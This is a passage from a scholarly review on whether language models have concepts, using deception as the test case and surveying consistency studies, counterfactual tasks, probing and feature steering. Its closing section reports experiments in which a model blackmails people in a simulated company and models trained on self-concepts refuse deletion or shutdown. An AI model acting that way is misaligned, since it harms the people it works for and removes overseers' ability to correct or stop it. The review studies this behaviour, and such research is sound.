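The closest successor, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The models had to define the rule by writing a computer program. In separate conversations, they also had to classify pairs of grids, create a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first one. Programs checked all the answers, so the labels are less open to dispute, although a few pairs can fit more than one rule.

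On 400 public puzzles, the models solved the standard task 63% to 89% of the time but passed all five of the new tests only 21% to 58% of the time. Some of this drop is inevitable, since passing five tests is harder than passing one. Chance also affected the results. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were common to both runs.

Beger and colleagues argue that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program, the program agreed with 99.1% of the model's right answers on other tests but only 21.1% of its wrong ones. A correct program has to disagree with most wrong answers, so this contrast means less than it seems to. The error rates on those other tests are more informative. By the researchers' counts, models that had written a correct program still got about 7% of classifications,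 16% of new pairs and 10% of attempts to work backwards wrong. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, the figures were 19%, 40% and 30%. Newer models therefore still sometimes fail to apply what they can define, but the puzzles are too different from haikus and biases to tell from them whether the gap has narrowed.

Defining the rule was the hardest of the five tests on the new puzzles, and the models wrote correct programs only 6% to 25% of the time. In the earlier study, definitions were the easiest part. A model can recall the definition of a haiku from its training text, but it has to work out the rule of a new puzzle. A good definition of a familiar concept is therefore weak evidence that a model has the concept.

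Other studies find similar gaps. In *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of ten test grids for 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23.17%. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) examines keeping track of what other people believe, which *deception* requires. On one set of stories, a Llama model recognized the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required using those states to predict or assess the characters' actions. On another set, no model's gap was larger than 8.5 percentage points, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

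Mancoridis and Hitzig studied the third kind of consistency in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts and 12 tests. In each test, a model produced something and then judged whether it was what the prompt had asked for. If C is the rate at which the two agreed and p is the rate expected by chance, then

adjusted agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p).

The average was 0.89 when models had to write a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when they had to write an invalid one. Since p is 1/2 for these tests, the models agreed with themselves 94.5% and 83.5% of the time. These average 89%, the same as in the 2025 study. The newer models were not obviously more consistent, but the two studies used different prompts and concepts, so the comparison doesn't rule out progress.

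Mancoridis and Hitzig also asked whether consistent models are more reliable, using medical mistakes by language models that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for differences in medical knowledge. They estimate that an increase of 0.1 in adjusted agreement goes with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. This is a correlation across only ten models, and it becomes much weaker without one of the 12 tests. Individual models were also no more prone to mistakes about the concepts they used most consistently. And a model that tends to say yes may look consistent for that reason alone. Still, the result gives no support to choosing a medical model for its consistency.

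### Inconsistency on the three accounts

On an inferential account, a model that applies a concept inconsistently with its own definition has failed to draw an inference. Suppose a model defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief, accepts that the seller sincerely trusted the garage, and still says that the seller deceived the buyer. If it often does this, "deception" doesn't have the inferential role that the model's definition suggests. For Brandom, the contradiction is a mistake that the model ought to correct, so we should ask whether the model corrects it when someone points it out.

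A model can be inconsistent and still refer to deception, just as Burge's patient misapplied "arthritis" but was still thinking about arthritis. On theories that explain reference by the functions of internal states, inconsistency matters mainly as evidence of what those states are. For example, one state might produce a model's definitions and another its verdicts, and training might have selected the state that produces the verdicts because it tracks falsehood.

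Inconsistency counts most against the claim that a model has a concept on an ability account, which holds that having a concept consists partly in being able to classify cases and produce examples. Contradictions scattered across unrelated cases may still be slips, but they give more reason for doubt if they all concern true but misleading statements.

A consistent model can still have the wrong concept. For example, a model used as a judge might define deception as causing a false belief by saying something false. It would judge that the seller who trusted the garage deceived the buyer, generate similar stories when asked for examples of deception, and later classify those stories as deception, however the question is worded. It would pass all three kinds of consistency test because it applies the same interpretation every time, but that interpretation leaves out intention and excludes true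 but misleading statements. Training a model only for consistency could make such an interpretation more stable without correcting it. To find out which concept a consistent model has, researchers need cases or changed rules that distinguish *deception* from similar concepts, and they have to decide for themselves which answers are right.

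## Counterfactual use and recombination

A judge that confuses deception with falsehood can be consistent, and it will also be right most of the time. In ordinary transcripts, people who deceive others usually say something false, know that it is false and do some harm. A model that has learned to detect only these accompanying features will give nearly the same verdicts as one that has the concept of deception, so more transcripts of the same kind won't distinguish the two models.

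Models seem to treat factual accuracy as a proxy for honesty. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) infers this tendency from the reasons models gave for their verdicts on honest and deceptive texts. Personal stories contained no facts the models could check, and the models often accepted deceptive ones because the tone seemed sincere.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, state the general problem with a function. Let f(x, w) be the right answer to question x in world w, where w covers the facts and rules that people normally take for granted. Most training text comes from the default world, w₀. If h(x, w) is the model's answer, then even

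h(x, w₀) = f(x, w₀) for every x

leaves open whether h and f agree in any other world. To find out, researchers have to change w.

### Three tests for *deception*

A minimal pair is two cases that differ only in the fact that decides the verdict. Suppose a garage writes to a seller that a car's brakes are worn, and the seller tells a buyer that they are sound. In one case, the seller reads the letter before the sale. In the other, the letter arrives a day late, and the seller believes the brakes are sound. The statement is false in both, so a model that checks only whether the statement is false will give the same verdict twice. A model that follows Chisholm and Feehan may classify both cases as deception, but it should still identify only the first seller as intending to mislead.

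Some published pairs are less well controlled. In one from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. In one version the salesperson has been told that the shirt is not cotton, and in the other that it is. The second version also promises a high reward for making the sale, so a model could tell the versions apart by the motive alone. It could also pass by detecting falsehood, because the salesperson's statement is true in the first version and false in the second.

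A changed-rule task replaces a familiar rule with a stipulated one. The new rule can change what a word means, for example by counting an act as "deceiving" someone only if the victim loses money. If a seller lies about a car's brakes and the buyer believes the lie but doesn't buy the car, the seller has deceived the buyer in the ordinary sense but not under the new rule.

A rule can also change how the world works. At an imaginary market, everyone says the opposite of what they mean about their goods, and every buyer knows this. A seller who knows that the brakes are worn says "These brakes are worn", and the buyer concludes that they are sound. The seller has deceived the buyer in the ordinary sense. The example tests whether a model can use its usual concept of deception in unfamiliar circumstances, rather than set it aside as the rule about money requires.

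The third kind of test combines known concepts in a new way. For example, if Ana deceives Ben into believing that Carl deceived her, the model might be asked whether Carl deceived Ana. On the traditional definition, a deceived person comes to believe something false, so Ben's belief is false and Carl did not deceive Ana. A model that merely reacts to the word "deceived" will answer that he did.

### Early changed-rule studies

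Wu and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4, on familiar and changed versions of 11 tasks. In the changed versions, the models added numbers in base 9, where 27 + 62 = 100, ran programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judged chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The researchers also asked easier questions to check whether a model had understood the new rule, such as which number comes next in base 9.

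GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the changed tasks. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, as expected if they were partly relying on memory. Giving them up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but didn't close it. Still, the models beat chance on most changed tasks, and models that were better at the familiar version were usually better at the changed one too. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They suspect that people could handle the new rules given enough time, but they didn't test any people.

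*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a task in which models must give the first digit of π after it is redefined as 462. The smallest model in every series did better than chance, but in over half the series the largest model did not. The usual meaning of π may have had a stronger influence on larger models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested newer models on this set of tasks, and their accuracy mostly held steady or improved as they reasoned for longer.

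### Familiar puzzles without the trick

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, made small changes to 158 easy Chinese word problems. One problem asks when two cars will meet if they start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other. In the changed version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. Average accuracy fell by 52 percentage points on the changed problems. The models may have taken the changes for typing errors and answered the question they thought the user had meant, so Yan and colleagues told them that the problems were correct and should be read literally. The average drop was still 47 points, although OpenAI's o1 improved from 30% to 41% on the changed problems.

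In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and on 100 people. In one of their 30 riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In the paired version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and there is no trick.

| | Riddles | Twins without a trick |
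| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' errors on the twins came from looking for a trick. The study also measured how well each model had memorized each riddle, by giving it the first 40% of the text and asking it to continue. Greater memorization was associated with higher odds of solving the riddle (odds ratio 1.43) but lower odds of solving its twin (0.76).

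This study may underestimate what current models can do, because Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning. Even so, the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 91% of all the questions right. Ending a question with "How is this possible?" also prompts the reader to look for a trick. An honest seller who talks like a swindler can likewise lead a model judge to suspect a trick, so a good set of minimal pairs should include sales patter about cars that are in good condition.

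Models do better in a study that is directly about deception. The law professor Roseanna Sommers had found that people see more consent when a lie is about terms that matter to the victim than when it is about the basic nature of what the victim agrees to. Yet they say the first kind of lie matters more. According to *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), seven of eight models reproduced both judgements, although legal doctrine would suggest the opposite about consent. But Sommers's results were already published, so the models may have been trained on text about them.

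### Invented words

An invented word should have no usual contexts for a model to memorize. A researcher could use only examples about cars to teach a model that to "plim" someone is to mislead them with a true statement. The model should then recognize that a landlord who tells a tenant that nobody complained last month, when the flat was empty, has plimmed the tenant but hasn't lied.

Researchers have to choose made-up words carefully. Linguists have used "wug" for decades, and in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), a Llama model had to define a new word from the phrase "he is always well-[new word]". It answered "a type of wug", when the right answer was "groomed".

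Models can learn a lot from one use of a word, however. *KoAGE* (2026) tested 13 models on new Korean words. Seeing a word in use raised accuracy by 13 points for institutional terms and by 20 to 21 points for the other two groups. Familiar words were harder to reinterpret. When the models had to say how a word had been formed, they often kept their earlier analysis even after reading the correct definition. Similarly, in *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), models that process images used invented names least often for objects that already had a name. Young children also resist second names for familiar things, so this reluctance is hardly a sign that a model lacks the concept.

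In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told the model Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one real word as another, for example "chair" as "dog", and then had it complete a sentence in which "dog" would normally come next. Over 870 pairs, the instruction raised the average probability of the redefined word ("chair" in this example) from 0% to 59%. But adding one ordinary sentence about a dog after the instruction made "dog" the more probable completion again.

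That reversal may be reasonable, even though it looks like forgetting a rule. Someone who agrees to interpret "chair" as "dog" can still call dogs "dogs". Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their test measures which words the model produces, while the instruction is about how to interpret them.

### New combinations

Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, used questions such as "Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?" about 798 phrases, each of which 12 people had rated on a five-point scale. The answer depends on both words, since a homemade cake is a cake but homemade money is not money. The phrases included 180 that did not appear in a large collection of web text, so these were probably new to both people and models.

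A model might handle such phrases by analogy, inferring that a counterfeit scarf is a scarf because a counterfeit watch is a watch and both are accessories. Ross and colleagues wrote a program that could use only analogies, and measured how far its predicted ratings differed from people's, with 0 meaning no difference. On the new phrases, the program scored 0.25 at best, while Llama 3 70B scored 0.17. This suggests that Llama did more than draw analogies, perhaps combining the meanings of the two words. However, the program had ratings for only 279 phrases, and Llama had far more possible analogies to draw on.

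The Personal Relation Task separates working out what a phrase means from finding what it refers to. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026) listed the friends, enemies, parents and children among six imaginary people, then asked about phrases such as "the friend of the parent of Amber". The answer was a formula for the phrase's sense, friend(parent(amber)), in one version of the task and the person, such as Felicia, in the other. In half the questions, arbitrary letters replaced the names and relations.

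Five models answered 1,280 questions each. The 32 people answered eight each, all about the shortest phrases.

| | Writing the formula | Finding the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models, all phrases | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| Models, shortest phrases | 95.8% | 90.3% |
| People, shortest phrases | 71.1% | 82.8% |

Evelo and colleagues conclude that models and people have opposite strengths, which they take to support Bender and Koller's view that models lack a connection to the world. Their detailed results suggest a simpler explanation. On the shortest phrases, models did better than people at both tasks. People struggled with formulas only when the formulas used letters. When the formulas were in English, people wrote 89% of them correctly, slightly above their 84% success rate at identifying persons.

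The letters also caused most of the models' difficulty. The models found the right person 93.5% of the time with English names but 66.1% with letters. On the longest phrases, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 89% to 25%, while a version trained to reason step by step fell only from 94% to 78%. Following arbitrary symbols through several steps seems to be the hard part. The "person" in this task is only another name or letter in the prompt, so finding Felicia is not evidence that a model's words refer to anything outside the text.

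### What a failure means

A model may fail a changed case because it lacks the concept or because it reasons badly. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) compares two kinds of question about computer programs. In the easier kind, a model predicts what a program will do if someone changes a value. In the harder kind, it must first infer a hidden value from what the program did, then predict what would have happened after a change. Models trained to reason answered nearly all of the easier questions correctly but fewer than half of the harder ones. They evidently understood what changing a value does, so their failures came from the extra step of inferring the hidden value.

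The market story also requires several steps. If a model says that the seller did not deceive the buyer, researchers can ask it what the buyer now believes about the brakes. A model that answers "that they are worn" has probably lost track of the custom. Another model might answer "that they are sound" and agree that the seller intended the buyer to believe this, but still deny the deception because the seller's words were true. That model is using a different concept.

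A model sometimes accepts a flawed definition because it interprets the wording charitably. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 69 altered definitions that no tested model recognized as wrong. One described a "conversational" system as one in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog", omitting that the interaction is between the user and the system. Many human readers would also supply the missing words.

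A model's refusal to adopt a new meaning for a word is similarly weak evidence about whether it understands the usual one. Someone who is told to treat π as 462 and still gives its first digit as 3 has disobeyed an instruction but knows what π is. Changing the facts of a case is therefore a better test of whether a model has the concept of deception than changing what "deception" means. Stipulated meanings still matter when a model acting as a judge has to apply a company's own definition.

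A model can also fail because the test is flawed. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026), the model Sonnet had to work out the meaning of an invented word that applied whenever a scene contained more objects than the one before. Its success rate went from 30% to 0% to 90% as the researchers changed only the prompt and the program that read its answers. The first program lost some replies, a new sentence about abstaining then discouraged the model from guessing, and a length limit cut off its reasoning before it could answer.

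### How far a finite test can go

Evans's Generality Constraint covers every sensible combination of a thinker's concepts, and no experiment can try them all. Suppose a model can think about 100 individuals and 100 properties, which gives 10,000 combinations. If researchers test 300 of these at random, a model that fails on 1% of all the combinations will still pass every test about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A perfect score is good evidence that failures are rare, but there could easily be dozens of failures. If these all involved deception by institutions, for example, they would matter a great deal to anyone using the model to audit companies.

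The estimate also applies only to the kind of combination the researchers sampled. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported that a small network had learned to recombine the words of artificial languages much as people do. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) tested the same network on languages with slightly different rules and found that it often failed.

It is also hard to be sure that a combination is new. *CompoST* (2025) points out that developers often keep their training data secret, and that even public data is too large to search for much more than exact matches. Even if the phrase "counterfeit scarf" never appears in the training data, the data may still describe fake scarves, which a search for the exact phrase would miss.

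Robert Hadley distinguished grades of systematicity in 1994. As *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy* (2025) explains, a system is only weakly systematic if it needs to have seen each word in every grammatical position before it can handle new sentences. A model trained on much of the web has seen most common words in all their positions, so tests with ordinary words seldom show more than weak systematicity. Tests with invented words can show more, for example if a model has seen "plim" only as a verb and correctly interprets it as a noun in "the plim that fooled the tenant".

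Despite these limits, the evidence favours a fairly general ability to recombine. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) reviews the research and finds stronger evidence of this ability in large language models than in earlier networks. The remaining failures include attaching properties to the wrong objects and mishandling rare combinations. These results are evidence that models have concepts if having a concept requires only broad, imperfect recombination. Anyone who thinks it requires handling every combination would have to explain why people, who also make mistakes, still have concepts.

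### Why the tests don't settle reference

Minimal pairs and changed facts are most useful to an inferentialist, because they show which facts a model treats as grounds for calling something deception. New combinations and the use of an invented word in a new setting matter most on an ability account.

None of these tests shows what a model's words or states refer to. A model trained on the books of Twin Earth could pass every test of *water* that our models pass, even though its word "water" would refer to XYZ.

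The tests can still rule out some candidates. If a model's verdict changes with what the seller knew while the statement stays false, the verdict doesn't depend only on whether the statement is false. But the model receives every item as text, so a state that tracks deception would produce the same answers as one that tracks descriptions of deception.

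## Probes, features and interventions inside the model

We can't tell from a model's answers alone how it produced them. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives the example of Maha, whose partner calls as she is driving home and asks her to pick up the children from school. When she comes home with the children, she may have used a map, on her phone or in her head, but she could also have tried every road in turn, or followed a habit of turning right that happened to lead to the school. If she comes home without them, she may still have a good map but have found the road blocked by roadworks.

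With a language model, researchers can look at the activations as well as the answers. They might find any of the following, and each finding is harder to establish than the one above it:

- A probe can decode deception from the activations.
- A state inside the model responds to deception and to little else.
- The model uses that state when it gives verdicts.
- Changing the state changes the model's behaviour as the concept *deception* predicts.

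### Decoding a property with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a property off a model's activations. To build one for deception, researchers run labelled transcripts through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the labels. A linear probe computes

P(deceptive) = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe is accurate on new transcripts, the activations carry information about deception.

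Yetman measures this information as the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

The pattern of activations that appeared in 80 of 100 deceptive transcripts and 45 of 900 others carries 0.21 bits of information about whether a transcript is deceptive. Our uncertainty is 0.47 bits before we check for the pattern and 0.26 bits on average afterwards. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that if representing something means carrying information about it, probes are directly relevant to whether a model represents the world.

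A probe can succeed by learning the task itself. If researchers trained a large network as a probe on a model's first layer, where the activations are little more than codes for words, the probe could learn to recognise deception from those codes, much as it could from the text. We would learn nothing from its success about what the model had worked out.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that measuring information can't distinguish a probe that finds a property in the activations from one that learns the task itself. Processing a sentence cannot add information about the sentence's properties. If different sentences also produce different activations, no information is lost, so the activations contain exactly as much information as the original sentence. The paper recommends always using the best probe available.

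Yetman recommends small, usually linear probes instead, because the model's later layers are more capable than a linear probe and so could extract any property that the probe can extract from an earlier layer. A powerful probe is better for measuring how much information is present, and a weak one for testing whether the information is in a form the model could easily use. A weak probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing, since later layers may be able to extract what the probe cannot.

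Researchers can check a probe by training it again on scrambled labels, or on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture. If the probe scores 90% on the trained model and 85% on the untrained one, the model's training has added little that the probe can detect.

Such controls matter because researchers can easily find patterns by accident. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because the researchers had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for how many they made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations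 of networks whose parameters are still random.

Suppose a researcher has 20 transcripts labelled for deception and searches a million features, each of which turns on or off at random. The chance that a given feature matches all 20 labels is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million, so the search will probably find a "deception feature" that matches all or nearly all of them. On 20 new transcripts, that feature would match about half the labels.

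### What else could the state be tracking?

A probe that passes these controls may still have found the wrong property. Yetman describes an experiment in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann trained probes to distinguish true from false statements using a Llama model's activations. The probes worked well at first, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some cases to below chance. They had probably found a property that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

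Yetman replies that such a probe still finds information about truth, even if the information is indirect. That is correct, but to know which concept a model has, we need to separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it.

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) discusses an image network that had learned to classify airfields and hangars. Researchers found that it responded strongly to the parts of pictures that showed planes, and concluded that it had learned the concept *airplane*. But Räz observes that the network may "see a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see a plane. Researchers could add pictures of shiny tubes that aren't planes, but any finite set of pictures fits more than one concept.

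Minimal pairs are as useful here as they are for testing answers. If a deception probe has found the right state, its output should change when the garage's letter reaches the seller before the sale instead of after it, although the seller's statement is false either way. The stories should also avoid the words "lie" and "deceive", since the state might just track vocabulary. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, which looked for the mechanisms by which models express emotions, likewise kept emotion words out of all its input texts so that those words could not explain differences in the activations.

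### Unit tests based on Fodor's conditions

A model may not use an internal state even if that state tracks deception and nothing else. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a driver uses only the information about streets. Yetman therefore counts a state as a representation if it carries information that the system can exploit, if exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the thing represented, and if the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman does not claim that these conditions are also sufficient for having a concept.

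Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested several such requirements on one set of models. They started from five conditions that Fodor set out in 1998: concepts are mental causes and effects, they apply to things in the world, they are constituents of thoughts and of other concepts, people learn many of them, and different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick turned these into four tests, leaving out learning because hardly anyone doubts that networks learn.

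The tests used image models, not language models. Three had already been trained on images, and two started from scratch. The researchers combined eight simple concepts (three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of outline) into 18 classes with invented names. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal row of ovals with clean outlines. Each class had 1,000 training images.

| Test | What the model must do | Result |
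| --- | --- | --- |
| Grounding | Change its label when the relevant visual property changes, and only then | Pass, with about 98% accuracy |
| Reuse | Represent "horizontal" the same way in classes that the probe has not seen | Pass, with about 75% accuracy when the probe had seen one class per concept and more when it had seen many |
| Modularity | Keep "oval" intact when researchers remove the layout from its activations | Largely a pass |
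| Causality | Lose the ability to tell layouts apart when researchers remove the layout | Fail for all five models |

To remove a concept, Lovering and Pavlick deleted the direction in the activations that best separated its instances from other images. When the concept was a layout, a probe could no longer detect it afterwards. The classifier still distinguished layouts far better than chance, so it must have relied on something the probe had not found.

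The model may have had separate symbols for *dax* and for its parts, and used only the symbol for *dax* to choose a label. Lovering and Pavlick also consider that their removal method may have been at fault, since it deleted only one direction at a time. Deleting more directions damaged every concept, including those they wanted to keep. They then examined the models layer by layer and found that classes became recognisable only after their parts did, as expected if the models built classes out of parts. But before the final layer, the probes for the parts and the classifier for the whole mostly made different mistakes on the same images.

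These results from 2022 show that a network can pass tests of grounding, reuse and modularity with states that its answers don't depend on. They don't show how current language models work, but a similar gap is possible there. A language model might contain separate, decodable states for the seller's intention and the buyer's false belief, while its verdict depends on a third state that responds to stories that sound like a swindle.

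### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that some language models use states of the right kind. Their main evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which let researchers find features without deciding in advance what to look for.

A feature is usually a direction in a layer's activation space. According to a widely held hypothesis, models represent more features in a layer than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference. If two directions are 80 degrees apart, activating one at strength 10 also activates the other at 10 × cos 80°, or about 1.7. One neuron may also take part in hundreds of features, so its activity alone is hard to interpret.

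A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the features again. It rewrites the activations x as a sum of directions dᵢ, each with a strength fᵢ, and training minimizes

‖x − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|.

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and try to work out what the feature responds to.

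In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. Its strongest responses were all to the bridge, though it also responded weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. Beckmann and Queloz see the feature as performing a central function of a concept, which is to bring many appearances of one thing under a single representation.

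They accept that a feature could respond to the bridge without representing it, since any good predictor of text will contain states that correlate with things in the world. They therefore add two criteria from Yetman and Williams. The feature must play a causal role in the model's behaviour towards the bridge, and the model must use the feature in a way that explains the model's success.

Steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model runs, provided the causal evidence. Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model then answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" instead of replying that it had none. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has a functional analogue of conceptual understanding, the most basic of the three kinds of understanding they distinguish. The other two are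 knowing how things stand in the world and grasping the principles behind the facts.

The experiment shows that the feature can affect what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the model uses the feature in ordinary operation, because the feature was set to ten times the highest value it normally reaches. The result is also not what we would expect from amplifying a concept of the bridge, since someone who can't stop thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge doesn't conclude that they are made of steel. A feature that only made words about the bridge more probable might have had much the same effect.

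Substituting one feature for another at normal strength would be a better test. Suppose a prompt describes the Golden Gate Bridge without naming it, and researchers replace the Golden Gate feature with one for the Brooklyn Bridge. If these features work as concepts, the model's answers should now place the bridge in New York, over the East River. Its answers about other things in the prompt should stay the same.

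A similar test for *deception* could use the story of the seller who trusted the garage. If researchers activate the deception feature while the model reads the story, the model should infer that the seller knew about the brakes. Given a rule that deception voids the sale, it should also infer that the sale is void. If the model only mentions lies more often, the feature has little to do with the concept's inferential role.

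### What sparse autoencoders miss

The case for features also depends on whether the tool finds the model's own features. Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that the sparse autoencoders of the time left out much of the information the model was using. When researchers replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model usually predicted text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

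Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that some features don't generalize beyond the autoencoder's training data, that some are statistical artefacts, and that people can misread what a feature responds to. Autoencoders may also split one feature into several narrower ones. In a related failure called absorption, a general feature doesn't activate in cases that a narrower one covers. For example, a deception feature might not respond to tax fraud because tax fraud has its own feature. Researchers who looked only at the deception feature could wrongly conclude that the model didn't classify tax fraud as deception.

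These problems weaken inventories of a model's concepts more than they weaken the claim about the bridge. Steering acts on the model itself, so the bridge feature affects Claude's answers even if the autoencoder missed thousands of other features. But an autoencoder's failure to find a feature for a concept is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Some researchers now doubt that neurons need to be untangled before they can be understood. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. In InceptionV1, an image model that had convinced many researchers that superposition occurs, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. Cammarata blames weak tools and faults in the model's design, and finds that 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret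 in a version with ordinary design improvements.

### Silencing the tipping point

In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) also studies neurons, but in large sets, and asks whether a model holds abstract patterns, such as the tipping point, separately from the topics they apply to, such as ecology or politics. This matters for recombination because a thinker with a single concept *tipping point* could apply it to an ecosystem, a legislature or a cell.

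Nordfors asked Qwen3.8-27B to name the pattern and the subject of a text, then asked again after setting a chosen group of neurons to zero. Each group contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total. Zeroing the neurons for the tipping-point pattern made the model name the wrong pattern, but it still identified the subject. When the neurons for the topic were zeroed instead, the model could no longer identify the subject but still named the right pattern. Zeroing the same number of random neurons did not change its answers. The demonstrations covered four patterns and 14 texts, including some in Chinese and Japanese.

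This is the kind of causal evidence that Lovering and Pavlick looked for and didn't find, and the control with random neurons makes it stronger. However, Nordfors does not explain how the groups were chosen, and the individual answers don't all fit the summary well. One text describes how an ecosystem collapses when stress passes a critical level. With the tipping-point concept silenced, the model called the pattern the Dunning-Kruger effect (people's tendency to overrate their own competence) and the subject "Ecological Nonsense", and wrote that the text's terms didn't exist in real ecology. Nordfors counts this as keeping the topic, but the model had lost more than one concept, because it treated a sensible text as nonsense.

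The test also requires the model only to name the pattern. Someone who forgot the phrase "tipping point" could still predict that a little more stress would make the ecosystem collapse. Researchers could ask the model for that prediction while the neurons are silenced. If it failed, but could still predict the course of a gradual decline, that would be much better evidence that the neurons carry the concept. It would still be far from enough to establish Nordfors's larger suggestion that this arrangement is the mechanism of a language model's intelligence.

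### Desperation, blackmail and "I"

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic report 171 internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes one of the Anthropic experiments, in which the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials in a simulated company. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the representation of desperation and suppressed the one for calm, and fell to zero when they steered in the opposite direction.

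Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the model has "functional emotions", but they don't mean that it feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross think the study found "abstract semantic representations of emotional concepts" rather than emotions. They argue that in people, an emotion such as fear has no single, consistent pattern in the brain, and that it reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation.

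If they are right, the study is better evidence for concepts than for emotions. Desperate people take drastic measures, and a model whose representation of desperation leads it to write drastic actions has connected the two, though the connection may be quite narrow. To have the concept *desperation*, a model should also be able to recognise desperation in others and reason about it calmly. The experiment doesn't show whether the state that pushed the model towards blackmail is also the one it uses to decide whether a character in a story is desperate. The same problem arises for *deception*, since a state that makes a model deceive people may not be the one it uses to recognise deceit.

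Researchers can also intervene by training a model further instead of editing its activations. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to when a model uses it. Depending on the version, "I" referred to the model's parameters, the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. The dialogues contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

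Models that had learned to identify with their parameters refused proposals to delete them 45 percentage points more often than before. Models that identified with the running process refused to end it 52 points more often. Resistance to other changes mostly fell. The models that identified with their parameters approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18% if an unrelated system would.

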